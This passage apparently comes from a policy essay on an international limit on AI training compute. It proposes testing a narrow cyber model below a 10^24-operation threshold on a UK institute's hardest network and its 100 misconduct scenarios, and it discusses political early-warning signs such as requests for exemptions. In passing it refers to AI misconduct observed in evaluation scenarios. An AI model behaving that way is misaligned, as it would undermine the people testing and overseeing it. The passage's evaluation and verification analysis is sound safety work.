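| What follows an accident in a permitted field? | The two governments use their incident channel, and inspections continue | Either side suspends inspections or loosens its limits on training |

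Comparing specialized and general models would be especially useful. Engineers could train a cyber model with fewer than 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit, and test it on the UK institute's hardest network. If it failed where general agents succeed, military hackers would have a lasting reason to want the ban lifted. If it succeeded, they would have less reason, but a strict ban would also do little to make cyberattacks less dangerous. Engineers could then run the same model through the institute's 100 scenarios to help show whether the misconduct comes with hacking skill or with generality.

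The political signs will take longer to appear and are easier to misread. For example, a government might keep its inspectors in place after an accident only because it was not yet ready to race. Requests for exemptions may be a better early warning, because a defense ministry that could do its work with narrow systems would have little need for them.
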